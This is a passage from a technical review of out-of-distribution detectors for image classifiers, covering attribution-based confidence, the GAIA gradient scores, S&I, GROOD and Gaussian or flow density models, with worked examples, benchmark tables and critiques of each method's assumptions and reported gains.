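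∂A_j/∂x_j = A_j/x_j + x_j ∫₀¹ α ∂²F(αx)/∂x_j² dα

They drop the last term, on the assumption that the linear part of the attribution dominates.

That term can be as large as the one they keep. For the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the ratio at x = 2 is 0.5 but the gradient is 0, so the dropped term is −0.5. A ReLU network's gradient is constant inside each linear region and jumps at the boundaries, and those jumps make up the dropped term.

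The other assumption can fail even when the dropped term is zero. For F = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), the second derivative with respect to x1 is zero. The gradient is 1, but the ratio is 0.5, because changing x1 also changes the attribution of x2.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer raised a related objection. IG exists to give importance to components whose gradient is zero, the reviewer pointed out, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. The same reviewer thought ABC did not need the theorem, since most people would accept that changing unimportant components rarely changes the answer.

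A more practical problem is that sensitivity describes the effect of a small change, but ABC sets components to zero. If the output is roughly linear, setting x_j to zero lowers it by A_j, not by A_j/x_j. Dividing by x_j therefore makes ABC sample dim pixels too often. Suppose class A has the logit 10·x1 + 3·x2, class B has 2, and the input is (0.01, 1). The attributions are 0.1 and 3, so the answer depends almost entirely on x2. But the ratios are 10 and 3, so ABC changes x1 in 77% of copies. Those copies keep the label A, so the score is 0.77. Choosing between the components at random would give 0.5, and choosing in proportion to |A_j| would give 0.03. ABC is therefore not always the conservative estimate that Jha and colleagues describe.

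The ratio is also undefined where x_j is zero, because the attribution is zero too. This affects most of an MNIST image. A program can set these ratios to zero, which is harmless in itself because replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. If the program uses the average gradient instead, it wastes copies on changes that have no effect, and ABC rises. In either case, ABC never tests evidence from empty space, such as the gaps on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

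A different baseline x′ would allow ABC to change black pixels. The denominator must then be x_j − x′_j for the ratio to remain the average gradient.

### What a threshold of 0.85 means in practice

Jha and colleagues tested ABC on a digit classifier with two OOD datasets, both easy far-OOD cases.

| Dataset | Contents | Share with ABC above 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits (ID) | 70% |
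| notMNIST | Letters in many typefaces | 26% |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 19% |

A detector with this threshold rejects 30% of good inputs and accepts about 20 to 25% of OOD ones. If it receives 990 digits and 10 pictures of clothing, it flags 297 digits and about eight of the clothing pictures, so 97% of its alarms are false. Accepting 95% of digits requires a lower threshold, which lets through at least as many OOD inputs.

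Results at a single threshold only loosely constrain the AUROC, which could be anywhere from 57% to 94% for FashionMNIST and from 52% to 92% for notMNIST. One NeurIPS reviewer had asked for the AUROC on misclassified inputs, because methods are hard to compare using plots of score distributions.

The ABC scores also fell, along with the classifier's accuracy, as Jha and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees. Most adversarial images, including those from patch attacks, had low scores. On the two OOD datasets, IG did better than plain gradients and slightly worse than DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging over several baselines.

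Jha and colleagues compared ABC with only one other method, a calibrated scaling model, which adjusts the logits using held-out data. They tested both on digits rotated by 50 degrees. They did not include MSP or Mahalanobis distance, which were already available, and the energy score and KNN came later. The reviewer who had asked for AUROC saw an added comparison with Platt scaling, a form of calibrated scaling, but still could not tell whether ABC was better. Jha and colleagues stress that ABC needs no held-out data, but the reviewer replied that people who train a network nearly always have some. The reviewer suggested combining the two scores to see whether ABC improves on calibration alone. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer recommended acceptance and asked for a simple demonstration against Platt scaling and a more detailed analysis of errors.

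The threshold does not carry over to other classifiers. *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric* (Fernandes, Raj and colleagues, 2020) used a threshold of 0.94 for a ResNet-50 that recognised faces. Fernandes and colleagues trained the network on the first 80% of the genuine faces in each collection of videos and tested it on the remaining 20% and on deepfakes, in which software had swapped the face. The genuine test faces scored above 0.94. But frames from one video are often nearly identical, so genuine faces from new recordings might score lower.

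### An attacker who knows the detector

The attacks in these experiments aimed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about ABC can also try to raise the ABC score, for example by manipulating the attributions. In the three-component example, the input (1, 0.5, 0.5) scored 0.4 because ABC changed x1 in 60% of copies. If the attacker could get ABC to change x1 in only 10% of copies, without changing how the answer depends on x1, the score would rise to 0.9.

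Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that a small change to an image can alter its attribution map while the predicted class stays the same. They searched for changes that altered the map as much as possible. The search took up to 300 steps, each changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increased the difference between the old and new maps, and no pixel could change by more than a fixed limit. A ReLU network's gradients are piecewise constant, which gives this search no direction to follow, so they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. The resulting images also worked against the original ReLU network.

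They tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 ImageNet images. For all three methods, even randomly changing each pixel by 8 brightness levels replaced, on average, more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. Deliberate changes had a much larger effect, without noticeably changing the classifier's confidence. In one example, the attributions for a correctly classified trailer truck moved to a cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three to manipulate, but still vulnerable.

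A NeurIPS reviewer applied this result to ABC, warning that an attacker who takes the IG map into account could give adversarial images high scores. Jha and colleagues reply that attacking a model together with its confidence measure is harder than attacking the model alone. This is plausible, because the attacker has to meet an extra condition with the same small change, but it doesn't show how much harder the attack becomes. In their masking paper, they argue that current attacks cannot fool both the model and its confidence measure, but their evidence comes from attacks that weren't designed to fool both.

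Another result from Ghorbani and colleagues weakens the reply. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured the angle between the direction that changes the attributions fastest and the direction that changes the class score fastest. The two directions were often nearly perpendicular, so an attacker may be able to adjust the attributions without undoing the change that fooled the classifier. They did not test this, since all their images kept the correct class.

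The attacker can also make the wrong answer more robust without manipulating the attributions, for example by spreading the evidence for it over many pixels or by raising the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker can use gradients to increase the average probability of the wrong class over the altered copies, which should also increase ABC. ABC itself has no useful gradient because it counts discrete answers.

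Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, discuss detectors that compare the classifier's answers on several altered versions of an image, as ABC does. They say a main limitation of these detectors is that attackers can design attacks to avoid them. Their experiments don't include ABC, but they do include another such detector, Feature Squeezing, which filters the image in several ways.

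In *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), IG ranks low on robustness but high on fidelity, which measures how well the attributions predict the effect of removing components. Smooth Grad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an input, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Choosing a more stable attribution method to resist manipulation may therefore make it harder to find the components on which the answer depends. Kiourti and colleagues also argue that earlier tests, including those of Ghorbani and colleagues, partly measure the network's fragility rather than the attribution method's. This distinction matters when comparing attribution methods, but the network's weaknesses affect a post-hoc detector either way.

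### ABC in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems in a report for Dstl, a British defence laboratory. Their design places three guards around a machine-learning sensor. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the sensor is known to perform poorly, a health guard checks for signs that the model is under stress, and a behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits.

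Bloomfield and colleagues propose ABC as a health guard, because an answer that changes easily suggests low model confidence. They advise against using it as an environment guard, since an OOD input may lie in a region where all similar inputs get the same wrong answer, which would make ABC high. They also ask whether ABC works when an input gets the same class as the baseline. If a digit classifier labels a black baseline image "1", blacking out pixels may never change the answer for an OOD input that it also labels "1".

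The builder should check the guard's threshold after every model update, although treating the model as a black box is claimed to make recalibration unnecessary. ABC is the probability that an answer stays the same under a particular kind of masking, not the probability that it is correct, so an updated model could be equally accurate and still have a different distribution of ABC scores. The model is also not fully a black box when the guard uses IG, which needs access to the network's gradients, although some other attribution methods do not.

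An autonomous vehicle also has little time to compute the score. IG with 200 steps already takes about as much computation as 600 forward passes, and classifying 100 altered copies adds another 100. The sequential test can reduce the number of copies but not the computation needed for IG.

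## Scoring attribution gradients inside the network

The masking detectors compute IG and then run the classifier at least once more on altered inputs. Gradients inside the network take less computation, because one backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every hidden unit. *GAIA* builds two detectors from these attribution gradients. GAIA-Z counts how many of them are non-zero, and GAIA-A measures their average size in each channel.

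Neither detector uses integrated gradients (IG). *GradPCA* lists IG among the attribution maps that GAIA inspects, but GAIA's equations contain no baseline image and no average along a path. They use only the gradient at the actual input and do not multiply it by the unit's activation.

The idea came from looking at attribution maps, which tended to outline the object in ImageNet photographs but were messy for OOD photographs. On a VGG16 network, the maps from early layers showed detail in both kinds of image, and the difference appeared only in deeper layers.

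### GAIA-Z: counting non-zero gradients

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of activations. GAIA-Z works in four steps:

1. Classify the input and take the logit of the predicted class.
2. Compute the gradient of that logit with respect to every unit in the chosen layers.
3. For each channel, find the share of positions with a non-zero gradient.
4. Square these shares, add them over all channels and layers, and take the square root. This is the Frobenius norm, and a high value marks the input as OOD.

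A unit's gradient is exactly zero if every route from the unit to the logit is blocked. A ReLU blocks the gradient when its input is negative, and max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. Average pooling doesn't block any routes, so in a network that averages its last feature map before the final linear layer, every position in that map has the same gradient, the class weight divided by the number of positions. Counting zeros in that map is therefore almost useless, and any signal has to come from earlier layers.

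Suppose a channel has four activations, a1 to a4, which feed two units, u1 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 1) and u2 = ReLU(a3 + a4 − 1). The logit is u1 + u2.

| Input | Activations | u1, u2 | Logit | Gradients | Non-zero share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (2, 1, 0.4, 0.4) | 2, 0 | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 50% |
| OOD | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 100% |

The logit is the same for both inputs, but GAIA-Z separates them. Counting the active units among u1 and u2 also separates them, and this simpler score needs no gradients. In a deep network the two counts are not identical, because a unit can affect the logit through many paths, but both depend on which ReLUs are off. *GAIA* does not compare its score with a count of active units, so its results don't show whether the backward pass is necessary.

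*GAIA* also proves that if the derivative with respect to a unit is zero everywhere, a broad family of attribution methods gives that unit zero importance. But GAIA-Z checks the derivative only at the input, where an important unit can have a zero gradient because the output has levelled off. The theorem also doesn't imply that OOD inputs should have fewer zeros. *GAIA* suggests that they do because a network uncertain about an unfamiliar input spreads importance over many units, which is plausible but unproven.

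### GAIA-A: the average gradient of each channel

GAIA-A starts from the gradient averaged over all positions in a channel, which Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method for images, uses to weight channels. On a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10, OOD images produced more extreme averages than ID images. Each channel's score has two components.

- The **inner component** is the size of the average gradient in the channel when the output is the sum of all activations in the network's last feature map.
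- The **output component** is the size of the average gradient in the last feature map when the output is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes.

GAIA-A divides the inner component by the square root of the output component, then combines the channels with the Frobenius norm, as GAIA-Z does.

The inner component measures how strongly a channel affects the last feature map as a whole, without reference to any class, so a high value is not evidence that the classifier reached its particular answer in an unusual way.

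The output component is closely related to confidence. With C classes, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to logit k is 1 − C·p_k. If ten classes are equally probable, all ten derivatives are zero. If one class has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, its derivative is −8.1 and each of the others is 0.9. *GAIA*'s supplement compares this component to the factor in GradNorm that measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. Inputs classified with high confidence tend to have a large output component, so dividing by it lowers their score.

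For example, suppose an ID input has an inner component of 0.02 and an output component of 0.04, and an OOD input has 0.03 and 0.01. The inner component alone is 1.5 times as large for the OOD input. After the division the scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the ratio doubles to 3.

In the main paper, GAIA-A averages the gradients and then takes the absolute value, but in the supplement it averages the absolute values. Anyone reimplementing it has to choose between the two. For two positions with gradients of 3 and −3, the first version gives 0 and the second gives 3.

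Both detectors are fast, and neither needs training data. On a V100 GPU with CIFAR images in batches of 128, GAIA-Z took 0.52 ms per image and GAIA-A took 1.01 ms, compared with 0.24 ms for MSP.

### Large gains on CIFAR, smaller ones on ImageNet

*GAIA* compares the two scores with nine other post-hoc detectors. Two of these edit activations. ReAct caps unusually high ones, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. WRN40 is a wide residual network, and BiT-S is a 101-layer residual network from Google.

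| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | CIFAR-10, WRN40 | CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | CIFAR-100, WRN40 | ImageNet, BiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.58% | 46.26% | 82.84% | 81.26% | 76.96% |
| KNN | 33.24% | 40.16% | 77.25% | 66.13% | 54.32% |
| ReAct | 26.75% | 39.67% | 74.51% | 74.67% | 57.66% |
| ASH | 26.36% | 39.97% | 80.70% | 79.80% | 32.18% |
| GAIA-Z | 3.26% | 17.96% | 29.10% | 38.63% | 52.92% |
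| GAIA-A | 12.73% | 18.78% | 68.97% | 36.29% | 37.42% |

On ResNet34, GAIA-Z beat the best competitor by 23 points on CIFAR-10 and 45 on CIFAR-100, far more than the one or two points that new detectors often gain. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this, because GAIA-Z's FPR95 varied by only about 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100 across five networks trained with different random seeds. The comparison was also fair to ASH, since *GAIA* reports ASH's best setting on each CIFAR network.

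On ImageNet, GAIA-A improved on GradNorm by 17 points but did worse than ASH and slightly worse than RankFeat (36.80%), which removes the dominant pattern from the feature matrix. GAIA-Z did well only on Textures, where it wrongly accepted 11% of the images, against 64% to 71% on the other three datasets. This may be because a texture fills the whole frame and so activates units at every position. If so, GAIA-Z might also flag ID close-ups. KNN, which doesn't use gradients, did about as well on Textures (12%).

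The CIFAR averages also obscure GAIA-Z's weakness on TinyImageNet, which consists of small crops from photographs of objects. It was GAIA-Z's worst OOD dataset on all four networks. The table compares TinyImageNet with SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

| Training data and network | GAIA-Z on SVHN | GAIA-Z on TinyImageNet | GAIA-A on TinyImageNet | MSP on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
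| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 2.47% | 6.26% | 16.45% | 53.11% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN40 | 4.05% | 53.31% | 30.98% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 15.73% | 63.85% | 68.61% | 75.21% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN40 | 15.19% | 87.06% | 53.37% | 76.94% |

On both WRN40 networks, GAIA-Z had a higher FPR95 than MSP on this dataset. The other OOD datasets contain house numbers, scenes and textures, which look much less like CIFAR's animals and vehicles. The large average gains therefore come mainly from far-OOD inputs.

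The better GAIA score also depends on the network. GAIA-Z led by 40 points on the CIFAR-100 ResNet34 but trailed by 15 on ImageNet. A builder without OOD examples has no obvious way to choose between the two scores.

### Which layers and which output carry the signal

*GAIA* describes both scores as free of hyperparameters, but the builder still chooses which layers to use. Each network has four blocks of layers, and the next table gives the average FPR95 when the score uses only some of these blocks. The CIFAR columns are for ResNet34.

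| Blocks used | GAIA-Z, CIFAR-10 | GAIA-Z, CIFAR-100 | GAIA-Z, ImageNet | GAIA-A, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.15% | 58.38% | 92.38% | 86.59% |
| 2 | 50.71% | 52.40% | 88.56% | 87.21% |
| 3 | 22.17% | 44.18% | 73.28% | 63.34% |
| 4 | 6.42% | 49.97% | 52.92% | 37.42% |
| 3 and 4 | 3.55% | 27.86% | 58.39% | 41.91% |
| All | 3.26% | 29.05% | 63.28% | 42.38% |

Deeper blocks usually work better. On CIFAR-100, combining blocks 3 and 4 lowers FPR95 by about 16 points compared with the better of the two alone. The main results use all blocks for CIFAR but only the last one for ImageNet. Using all blocks on ImageNet would give GAIA-A an FPR95 of 42%, still much better than GradNorm's 55%.

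The Frobenius norm reduces the influence of early layers, which contribute many small values. Suppose a hundred channels each score 0.1 and one deep channel scores 1 for an ID input and 3 for an OOD input. A plain sum rises by 18%, from 11 to 13, while the Frobenius norm more than doubles, from 1.41 to 3.16. *GAIA* compares several norms and reports that this one worked best.

A second set of experiments varied the output that GAIA-A differentiates. All of them used ImageNet.

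| Version of GAIA-A | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | 70.99% | 78.08% |
| Output component only | 67.02% | 84.46% |
| Inner component only | 56.72% | 84.62% |
| Inner ÷ square root of output | 37.42% | 91.90% |
| Inner ÷ output | 48.18% | 90.88% |
| Inner ÷ output squared | 62.34% | 87.07% |

The version that attributes only the predicted class, which is the closest to an ordinary explanation, did worst, with an AUROC slightly below MSP's 79.29%. GAIA-A's success on ImageNet is therefore weak support for the idea that OOD inputs can be detected by unusual attributions for the predicted class.

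The two components complement each other, however. Each has an AUROC of about 84.5% alone, and together they reach 91.9%. Because the output component is a kind of confidence, this is some evidence that gradients from inside the network contain information that confidence lacks. But the square root matters a lot, and *GAIA* reports the alternatives on the same four OOD datasets as the final result. If the exponent was chosen using those results, 37.42% is optimistic.

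A score that uses no gradients comes about as close to ASH on these datasets as GAIA-A does. Igoe and colleagues multiplied energy by feature size, and this score, tuned on the test data, had an AUROC of 91.7%, 0.2 points below GAIA-A. The two studies probably used very similar set-ups, since they report nearly the same AUROC for GradNorm.

### Why transformers are difficult

*GAIA* reports, without giving figures, that the method performs worse on vision transformers. Its explanation is that transformers encode the position of each image patch separately, which makes attribution harder, and that attribution methods for convolutional networks rarely suit transformers.

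GAIA-Z has a more basic problem with vision transformers, because nearly every unit has a non-zero gradient whatever the input. These models normally replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function whose gradient is almost never exactly zero. Attention also gives every patch a positive weight, so it rarely blocks a path through the network completely. The zeros that do occur don't help separate ID from OOD images. Many transformers classify from one special token, so the other tokens leaving the last layer have a gradient of zero for every image.

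One could count gradients with magnitudes below a small threshold instead of exact zeros, but the threshold would need tuning, and its meaning would change with the overall size of the gradients. The same problem affects convolutional networks with GELU, such as ConvNeXt. GAIA-A doesn't need exact zeros, so it can run on all these networks.

### An independent test of GAIA-A

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran GAIA-A and 39 other detectors on medical and industrial images. Their main test used classifiers that label skin lesions as benign or malignant. The training photographs showed only skin, while the OOD photographs also contained ink marks or colour charts. They trained 25 networks of each type and separated the OOD images by whether the foreign object was similar in colour to a lesion. The table gives AUROC for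 GAIA-A, with MSP in brackets.

| Network | Ink, similar colour | Ink, other colours | Chart, similar colour | Chart, other colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 68.9% (69.8%) | 65.6% (68.7%) | 50.6% (57.5%) | 47.7% (55.4%) |
| VGG16 | 48.9% (60.1%) | 34.9% (59.8%) | 42.8% (45.5%) | 42.3% (45.0%) |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 34.8% (69.2%) | 31.2% (69.1%) | 34.2% (58.7%) | 37.2% (58.6%) |

In the first set of tests, GAIA-A did worse than MSP for every combination of network and OOD group. Anthony and colleagues also tested photographs of pills and metal nuts with ink on them, although these included only 34 OOD images. Across both sets, GAIA-A had an AUROC below 50% in 18 of 24 combinations and did worse than MSP in 23.

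The comparison with MSP is fair because neither score had settings to adjust. Comparisons with several other detectors are less fair. For example, KNN reached 91% on colour charts with ResNet18, but that was the best of 330 combinations of layer and number of neighbours, selected using the OOD images themselves.

The transformer AUROCs are so far below 50% that GAIA-A must be separating ID from OOD inputs to some extent, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on the lesion images to between 63% and 69%. But as with concentration scores, a builder could learn the right direction only from OOD examples. GAIA fixes the direction in advance for every network, which keeps the method simple but means ID data can't be used to correct it.

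These results are compatible with GAIA's gains on CIFAR. GAIA's own tests replaced the whole scene, whereas the OOD images here still show a lesion of the kind the classifier was trained on, with a small foreign object beside it. The classifiers here also had only two classes, so the output component may behave differently. The tests show that GAIA-A's success on benchmarks of unfamiliar scenes doesn't extend to small artefacts, which may well appear in the images given to a deployed medical classifier.

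GAIA-A was also sensitive to how the network was trained. When Anthony and colleagues randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation slightly during training, the accuracy of their ResNet18 networks fell by only 0.1 points. But GAIA-A's AUROC fell from 69% to 49% on ink of a similar colour, and from 66% to 53% on other ink. MSP's AUROC fell by six points on ink of a similar colour and rose by three on other ink.

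### Splitting and Integrating: a path through adversarial examples

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Splitting & Integrating*, argue that counting non-zero gradients is unreliable because small random changes to an ID input can produce the same pattern as an OOD input. This could happen in the four-activation example if noise added 0.15 to each of the last two activations of the ID input, switching on u2. The logit would rise only from 2 to 2.1, but the non-zero share would double to 100%, the same as for the OOD input.

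S&I treats the network as a series of layers and creates adversarial examples step by step at each one. It then integrates the attribution gradients along the path from the adversarial example to the actual input. The adversarial example replaces the black image or other baseline used in ordinary IG.

S&I is the closest of these methods to integrated gradients because it averages gradients over a path that ends at the input. But its starting point differs for every input, and its path may not be straight because it is built from successive attack steps. The result that a straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry therefore does not support S&I.

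Averaging also changes what a zero means, because the average is normally zero only if the gradient is zero at every point on the path. If a unit's gradient is 0 at three points and 1 at the fourth, the average is 0.25. A zero would therefore mark a unit that stays irrelevant throughout the neighbourhood of the input. This could make the count of zeros less sensitive to a single ReLU switching on, but it would also leave fewer zeros to count.

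The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) states that S&I distinguishes inputs more accurately than earlier gradient methods, but the published averages hardly support this. The table compares S&I's FPR95 with GAIA's own figures.

| Training data and network | S&I | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 29.05% | 29.10% | 68.97% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN40 | 38.61% | 38.63% | 36.29% |
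| ImageNet, BiT-S | 37.31% | 52.92% | 37.42% |

S&I beats the better GAIA score by 0.05 points in the first row and 0.11 in the last, or about 5 and 11 OOD images in 10,000. In the second row, GAIA-A is ahead by more than two points. Retraining the CIFAR-100 ResNet34 with another random seed changes GAIA-Z's score by about three points, so the difference in the first row is far too small to count as a gain. In GAIA's own ablation, GAIA-Z with all blocks scores 29.05%, the same as S&I.

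Both papers name the same training data and networks. Their averages are so close that the papers probably share network weights and OOD images too. If they don't, differences this small mean even less. S&I's results match GAIA-Z's on CIFAR-100 and GAIA-A's on ImageNet, which also suggests that S&I may apply GAIA's two scores to its integrated gradients and barely change how inputs are ranked. Only a larger improvement in a direct comparison would justify the extra passes through the network.

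### GROOD: gradients with respect to an artificial OOD example

GAIA's difficulty with TinyImageNet leaves it unclear whether gradients can help with near-OOD inputs. In *GROOD*, ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues (2023) designed a detector with such inputs in mind and followed OpenOOD's test procedure. The detector uses gradients, but not attributions for the input or for hidden units.

GROOD computes the mean feature vector of each class and adds one artificial OOD prototype. To build this prototype without real OOD data, ElAraby and colleagues mix training examples inside the network. For a new input with features h, the detector computes the distances to all the prototypes, makes them negative and uses them as logits. Softmax then gives p_ood, the probability of the artificial OOD class. Finally, GROOD treats the input as a member of a known class and asks how the loss would change if the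 OOD prototype moved. The answer is the gradient

p_ood × (h − q) / ‖h − q‖

where q is the OOD prototype. The length of this gradient is p_ood, and its direction runs from the OOD prototype to the input's features. The detector stores the gradients of the training examples and uses the distance to the nearest one as its score.

Suppose two classes have prototypes at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the OOD prototype is at (3, 4). An input with features (0, 1) is close to the first class and has a p_ood of 3.7% and a gradient of about (−0.03, −0.03). An input at (3, 1), halfway between the classes, has a p_ood of 37% and a gradient of (0, −0.37). If most training inputs have gradients like the first input's, the second input's gradient is unusual.

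The formula needs only the features and the prototypes, so a program can compute the score without backpropagation. Igoe and colleagues' objection to GradNorm, that the gradient contains no information beyond what is in the features, applies here too. GROOD is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector on transformed features. The transformation may still be useful, because it shrinks the differences among inputs close to a class mean and enlarges those among inputs near the OOD prototype.

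ElAraby and colleagues report that GROOD outperformed established detectors, particularly on ImageNet, and that it works on both residual networks and vision transformers. The second result makes sense because GROOD needs only the last layer's features and doesn't depend on ReLUs or exact zeros. They support the choice of gradients partly with two-dimensional plots in which ID and OOD inputs look better separated by their gradients than by their features. Such plots distort distances, so the relevant comparison is between GROOD and KNN on the same features.

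The method also depends on where the OOD prototype lies. In one experiment, ElAraby and colleagues found that using an idealised prototype significantly improved detection. A builder who does not know which OOD inputs to expect has to rely on the artificial prototype.

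## Fitting a density model to attributions and features

GAIA uses fixed formulas to decide which gradients are suspicious, so it cannot use ID data to correct a formula whose direction is wrong. A density model learns from ID data which vectors of features, attributions or both are common, and assigns low density to the rest.

### From attributions to a threshold

A builder can make such a detector in six steps.

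1. **Collect.** Run the classifier on ID inputs that it did not train on. For each one, store the features, the logit of the predicted class and the attributions for that class.
2. **Normalise.** Divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute values, so that the detector does not simply recover the logit. Keep the logit as a separate number.
3. **Reduce.** Pool or project the attributions until the vector is short enough to model.
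4. **Choose** a density model.
5. **Fit** it to one part of the data.
6. **Set the threshold** on another part, at the value that accepts 95% of those inputs.

Held-out inputs are better for the first step because training pulls the features of the training examples closer to their class means than those of new inputs. Most feature detectors use the training set anyway because it is much larger. With attributions, computing time also limits how many inputs can be used. At 0.3 seconds per image for 200-step IG, the 1.28 million ImageNet training images would take more than four days on one processor.

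For the third step, a program can divide a 224 × 224 attribution map into a 7 × 7 grid and sum the positive and negative attributions separately in each block. The absolute values of these 98 sums always add up to one, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 97, and their covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping one value solves this, and the choice of value doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance.

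Principal component analysis (PCA) is an alternative to pooling that keeps the directions in which the ID attributions vary most. It first discards the directions in which they vary least, but an anomaly may be easiest to see in one of those directions.

The last step needs fresh data because a density model fits the examples used to build it better than it fits new ones. Suppose each example has 100 values that follow a joint Gaussian distribution exactly, and the builder estimates the mean and covariance matrix from n examples. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those examples is then always 100, but for new ID inputs it is 100 × (n + 1)/(n − 102).

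| Examples used for fitting | Average squared distance of those examples | Average squared distance of new ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 205 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 111 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 |

Fitting the density model and setting the threshold on the same 200 examples would make the detector reject almost every new ID input. Setting the threshold requires less data than fitting the model. With 1,000 inputs not used to fit the model, the share of future ID inputs that the detector accepts has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and with 100 it is 2.2 points.

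### Choosing the density model

| Model | ID examples needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class, shared covariance matrix | Several times the length of the vector, over all classes together | Too loose for compact classes and too tight for spread-out ones |
| One Gaussian per class, separate covariance matrices | Several times the length of the vector, in every class | The matrix is noisy or has no inverse |
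| Gaussian mixture | Several times the length of the vector, in every component | A component shrinks onto a few examples |
| Nearest neighbours | Well over k in every class | Long vectors are all about equally far apart |
| Normalizing flow | No simple rule | Good fit to the training examples, poor fit to new ID inputs |

**Class-wise Gaussians** give the Mahalanobis score. If v is the vector, μ_c the mean of class c and Σ the shared covariance matrix, the score is

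S(v) = −min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

The minimum selects the class whose mean is nearest. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A separate matrix for each class would need more than 2,048 examples of that class to be invertible, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 per class. Separate matrices are feasible on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, when using a typical small residual network with 512 features.

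With a **Gaussian mixture**, the person building the model chooses the number of Gaussian components instead of using one per class. An iterative procedure then alternates between assigning examples to components and refitting the components. If a component is fitted to a single example, its variance can shrink towards zero and the likelihood grows without limit, so the program has to enforce a minimum variance.

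**Nearest-neighbour distance** assumes no particular shape, but it needs stored examples close to every normal input, which is hard to achieve with long vectors. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube holding 1% of them spans 10% of each side in two dimensions but 95% of each side in 100 dimensions. Real features and attributions are less evenly spread, so the method works better than this suggests. The choice of k depends on the amount of data. With 50 held-out images per class and k = 50, the k-th neighbour will often belong to another class. A variant, the **local outlier factor** (LOF), compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, so it can allow for some classes being more spread out than others.

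A **normalizing flow** is an invertible network f that turns the data into a simple distribution, such as a standard Gaussian with density q. The density of the original vector is then

log p(v) = log q(f(v)) + log |det ∂f/∂v|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around v. A flow can fit curved and lopsided distributions that a Gaussian cannot, but it needs enough data to learn their shape. The builder can check for overfitting by comparing the likelihood of the training examples with that of new ID inputs.

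### What normalisation does to a Gaussian fit

The best evidence on how Gaussian models fail comes from features. Müller and Hein (2025) investigated in *Mahalanobis++* why Mahalanobis distance detects out-of-distribution inputs very well with some ImageNet classifiers and badly with others that are just as accurate. In the classifiers where it failed, features had far more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, and the lengths of the feature vectors varied widely within and between classes.

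A shared covariance matrix works badly when classes differ in variance. Suppose class A has a variance of 9 along some direction, class B has a variance of 1, and the classes are equally large. The shared variance is then 5. An input four units from B's mean gets a squared distance of 16/5 = 3.2, although B's own variance would give 16. The detector therefore accepts inputs that are very unusual for B and rejects too many ordinary inputs from A.

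The length of the feature vector also affected the score directly. On the transformer SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors scored as normal whether they were ID or OOD. Black and other single-colour images produce small activations, so the detector often accepted them.

The remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before fitting and scoring. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. Scaling reduced average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements for 41 of the 44 classifiers. KNN averaged 48.9%. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, scaling reduced FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. In a separate test of three classifiers on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the unnormalised distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 kinds, while the normalised distance failed on none.

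Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with the same recipe. Their feature lengths already matched what a Gaussian predicts, so normalisation only discarded information, and FPR95 rose by almost three points. A builder can check for this without OOD data by comparing the spread of feature lengths with the spread of lengths in samples drawn from the fitted Gaussians.

Attributions are likely to have similar problems, although Müller and Hein did not test them. Attribution shares are never negative, and many are close to zero while a few are large, so their distribution is skewed. Taking the square root of each share reduces the skew. It also gives every vector a length of one, because the shares sum to one.

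Müller and Hein add that Gaussian mixtures have worked on small datasets when the classifier's training was changed, but that attempts to use them as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale have so far failed.

### Whether a more flexible model helps

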